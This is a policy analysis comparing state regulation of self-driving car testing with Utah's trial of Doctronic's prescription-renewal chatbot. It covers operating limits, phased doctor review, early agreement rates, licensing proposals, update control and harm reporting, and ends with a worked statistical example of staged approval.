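Arizona never required companies to obtain a series of permits. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 order told state agencies to support testing. His 2018 order let companies remove the driver once they stated in writing that the car would obey traffic law and stop safely if its software failed.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its testing to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed it. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and Ducey suspended its testing there eight days later.

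A California permit might not have prevented her death, because California also allowed test cars with a single driver. But the episode shows a weakness of letting each state set its own conditions. A company that dislikes one state's conditions can test in another, so the least demanding state may attract the companies that most need supervision.

Arizona learned that it sometimes had to intervene, but it kept its approach, and its legislature wrote similar conditions for driverless cars into law in 2021. Public driverless rides also began there nearly three years before San Francisco had paid service at all hours. California learned from Cruise that it needed more precise powers than a full suspension, and its 2026 rules provide them.

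Waymo has a good record in both states, so its own caution probably mattered more than either state's rules. Permits matter more for less careful companies.

### Operating limits for clinical software

The operating limits of a driverless taxi cover things like streets, speeds and weather. Those of a clinical program have to specify patients, conditions, drugs and settings. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a detailed example. It lets Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions within these limits:

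| Kind of limit | What the agreement allows |
|---|---|
| Patients | Utah residents who have proved their identity and already have a prescription |
| Conditions | Mostly common long-term ones, such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression |
| Drugs | About 190 listed drugs, with no controlled substances |
| Actions | Renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, with no new prescriptions or changes to treatment |
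| Setting | Doctronic's website, with access to a national pharmacy database |
| Referral to a doctor | A newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, a complicated case, signs of a drug-related problem, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |

Operating limits only work if the software can detect when it has reached them. A car's sensors can detect rain, but Doctronic's chatbot has to ask patients about most changes in their health. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has received, but not recent kidney tests or the reason for a hospital stay.

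In May 2026, the state's AI office considered making access to a patient's full medical record a condition of renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended a weaker rule. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would ask those who refused why. The office worried that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without seeing a full record.

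The comparison with pharmacists is weaker for repeated renewals. An emergency refill covers a patient until a doctor can respond, while a patient who keeps renewing online may go longer without anyone noticing that the drug no longer suits her. According to the memorandum itself, a patient's history matters most in managing long-term disease.

The office also argued that full records would add little because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum proposed requiring current test results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, so the list evidently still included some drugs for which test results matter.

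Its proposal for the anti-clotting drugs shows how detailed an operating limit may need to be. Before each renewal, the chatbot would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery, among other things. Any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that.

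### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's AI office can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product and the state can collect data. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the service opened in January 2026. Human review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
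2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews each one afterward.
3. After that, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI's decisions. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue the company, but the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorized. Meanwhile, Doctronic's public terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The insurance does a patient little good if the company can use those terms to defeat her claim. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

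Utah had little evidence about renewals before the trial began. Doctronic's proposal relied on its own study of 500 urgent care visits, in which its AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

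### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
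| Referred the patient to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Referred the patient to a doctor | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases, compared with 91% for the first doctor alone. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted.

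The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent stomach ulcer, the doctor could approve the same dangerous renewal. The state has begun an independent review, which will be more useful if its reviewers can see patients' full records.

Doctronic's agreement lists how often its system agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no passing score. Utah's later trials include passing scores. For example, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both thresholds.

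Even a competent doctor could miss a high passing score, though. The State of Utah said in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If two competent doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, a third would probably fail Legion's test, so the passing score should depend on how often doctors agree with one another. Automation bias could raise the software's score, so reviewers should decide each case before they see its answer.

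### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical board learned about the trial only after it had begun. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial in a letter dated April 20 and signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their situation has often changed.

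The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which patients would receive drugs before any doctor had looked at the request.

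Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping control of prescriptions, but their concerns about blood thinners could still be right. After board members raised concerns about particular drugs, the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state could have learned about that problem before the launch by asking the board.

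The two sides have since formed a working group. Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, so Doctronic's AI had not yet renewed prescriptions on its own. The first 12 months, counted from the signatures, ended in October 2026, and the trial needs an extension to continue.

Utah's wider program has moved faster than Doctronic's trial. In October, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor checks every case afterward. To move between stages, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

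Mild-to-moderate acne is a sensible place to start because choosing the wrong cream is rarely fatal. But if a stage includes 100 patients and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. Utah also allowed software to start new treatments before the state had published evidence that software could safely renew old ones unsupervised. If each new trial goes a little further than the last, the state could expand AI prescribing much faster than the evidence from any one trial would justify.

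### Licensing software like a doctor

Utah's waivers are temporary, and the state is considering what should replace them. One possibility is to license AI somewhat as states license doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework for clinical AI in JAMA in May 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will give better care than doctors who use it, but they agree that medicine needs a way to decide which systems may practice.

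Utah outlined a version of this idea in its presentation to the board, in which the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce standards afterward. Bressman (2026) criticizes the state's present approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, but he too favors common standards for judging when AI is ready to practice.

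A license has an advantage over a single approval because the state can restrict or revoke it when performance declines. A license would also give one body responsibility for software that is both a device and a practitioner. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbot.

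The comparison with a doctor's license fails in two ways. A medical license is broad, because states trust doctors to recognize what they can't do and refer those patients elsewhere. Software may handle asthma drugs well and fail badly on blood thinners, so its license should name specific tasks. An update can also change how a program handles every patient overnight, whereas a doctor is still the same person a year after passing an exam.

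In another approach, the federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health has started a program called ADVOCATE to develop AI agents that manage patients' heart conditions between appointments. One agent would deal with patients and another would supervise it. The program aims to obtain FDA authorization.

A supervising agent wouldn't get bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the first agent if both use similar models. The program would need to test the supervisor with planted errors, including ones the first agent tends to make.

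ADVOCATE would produce evidence that applies nationwide, but other states may not have to accept Utah's. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. A company that fails one state's test could move to another state, as Uber did when it left California. States could reduce that risk by sharing their results and asking every applicant about trials elsewhere.

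### When an update needs new evidence

In 2026 a robotaxi drove into floodwater, and the company recalled the software across its fleet. In a recall like this, the company sends out new software instead of calling the cars in to a garage. The update can correct the fault in every car, but it can also introduce a new fault.

An update that widens the operating limits needs new evidence about whatever it adds, such as another drug or a snowy city. An update that changes decisions within the existing limits needs a comparison with the previous version. Changes that affect neither the limits nor the decisions, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the website, don't need new evidence or a comparison.

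A company can compare the two versions cheaply by running both on stored cases. If they disagree on 150 of 10,000 past prescription requests, doctors can concentrate on those 150. The method works less well if the new version asks different questions, because the stored conversations contain only answers to the old ones. The company would then have to test the new version on real patients or actors.

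In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed the FDA to approve some future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three main parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods and passing scores it will use to test them
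- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from one camera. Its plan might allow it to add a second camera if the software detects at least 87% of cases in 1,000 new photographs from that camera. The photographs would have to include enough patients with the disease to measure this rate reliably. The company could then add the camera without a new application. It couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing glaucoma, because that would be a new intended use.

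These plans make sense for changes that the maker can describe and measure. They are harder to write for a chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying language model, since the replacement could alter every conversation. The maker also runs the tests itself, so the FDA has to rely on it to report failures honestly.

Doctronic doesn't have such a plan. Its agreement promises regular updates and continuous improvement, but the three phases are based on the number of patients, regardless of the software version. Doctors could review one version's renewals for 250 patients, and the company could then release a different version. The law professor Michelle Mello warned in JAMA Health Forum that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

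Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, has said the company can "tune the system" to refer fewer patients. This should count as a major change. In the first results, 87 of every 280 patients referred to a doctor didn't need to be, but the other 193 did. Referring fewer patients could save time for the 87, but it could also let some of the 193 receive drugs they shouldn't have. Before the company uses a new setting, doctors should review the cases it would no longer refer.

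### Reporting harm after release

A federal order requires driverless car companies to report crashes, whether or not anyone thinks the software was at fault. Reporting for medical devices depends more on someone suspecting that the device played a part. A maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths that a device may have caused, but ordinary doctors' offices don't. Software that isn't legally a device falls outside these rules.

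Utah requires more from Doctronic in some respects. The company must send monthly reports on renewals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with its AI. It must also report any harm it becomes aware of from a renewal.

Unlike a robotaxi company after a crash, the maker of clinical software often has no way of knowing that its product has made a mistake. Before the maker of a diagnostic program can report a missed disease, someone has to discover the disease, realize it was detectable earlier, find out that software cleared the patient, and tell the company. If each of these four steps followed the one before it only half the time, the company would learn of about six of every 100 missed cases.

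After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is only mildly reassuring because doctors were approving every renewal, and a patient who had a bleed might have gone to a hospital that knew nothing about Doctronic.

Regulators could look for harm instead of waiting for reports. Utah could compare hospital admissions among people who used the service with those among similar patients who renewed their prescriptions elsewhere. The comparison would also show whether the service helps. Doctronic's founders cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed, but the state has no good evidence yet that the trial gets more people to take theirs.

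### A worked example

Suppose a state wants to let a program renew prescriptions for two common blood pressure drugs. Independent doctors with access to full records first examine ordinary renewals and judge that 2% were unsafe, meaning someone should have stopped or changed the drug. The state uses this rate as the human baseline and publishes the requirements for each stage before the trial begins.

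| Stage | What the program may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Nothing that affects patients | It refers at least 290 of 300 patients for whom renewal would have been dangerous |
| Approval beforehand | Recommend renewals, which a doctor must approve | No more than 12 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe |
| Review afterward | Renew 5,000 prescriptions, with independent doctors checking each one within a day | Unsafe renewals stay below 2%, and emergency visits are no more common than in a randomly chosen group using ordinary clinics |
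| Sampling | Renew prescriptions for anyone within the limits | Independent doctors keep checking 10% of renewals |

The limit of 12 is lower than the 20 that a 2% rate would produce on average, to make it unlikely that a bad program passes by chance. A program with a true rate of 2% would have about a 4% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 1% would have about a 79% chance.

Comparing emergency visits can detect only fairly large harms. If 3% of patients normally visited an emergency room within 90 days, about 150 people in each group of 5,000 would. The trial would probably detect an increase of a third but could easily miss an increase of a tenth.

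The state also sets a stopping rule. If independent doctors find eight or more unsafe renewals in any block of 200 they check, a doctor must again approve every renewal beforehand until the company has found and corrected the cause. A program in which 1% of renewals are unsafe would trigger the rule in about one block in 1,000. If a faulty update raised the rate to 4%, there would be about a 90% chance of triggering the rule within three blocks. Any death or serious injury that a renewal may have caused would also pause the program while someone outside the company investigated.

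How quickly the rule takes effect depends on what share of renewals doctors check. If they check all of them, three blocks cover 600 renewals, about 24 of them unsafe after the faulty update. If they check only 10%, three blocks cover 6,000 renewals, about 240 of them unsafe. The state therefore requires the company to return to having doctors check every renewal for the first 600 renewals after any update that changes the program's decisions.

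Two years later, the company asks to add a blood thinner. Its success with blood pressure drugs is evidence that it can verify identities and run the service, but not that its software can recognize internal bleeding. For the new drug, the company starts again by testing its software on past cases, under separate referral rules.

A 2% rate of unsafe renewals would also be too high for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, so the state requires evidence that the rate is below 0.5%. In a trial of 1,000 recommendations, the state could allow only one to be unsafe, and a good program with a true rate of 0.2% would fail about 60% of the time. In a trial of 3,000, it could allow eight, and the same program would pass about 85% of the time. The company would have a good reason to choose the larger trial, even though it would take longer.
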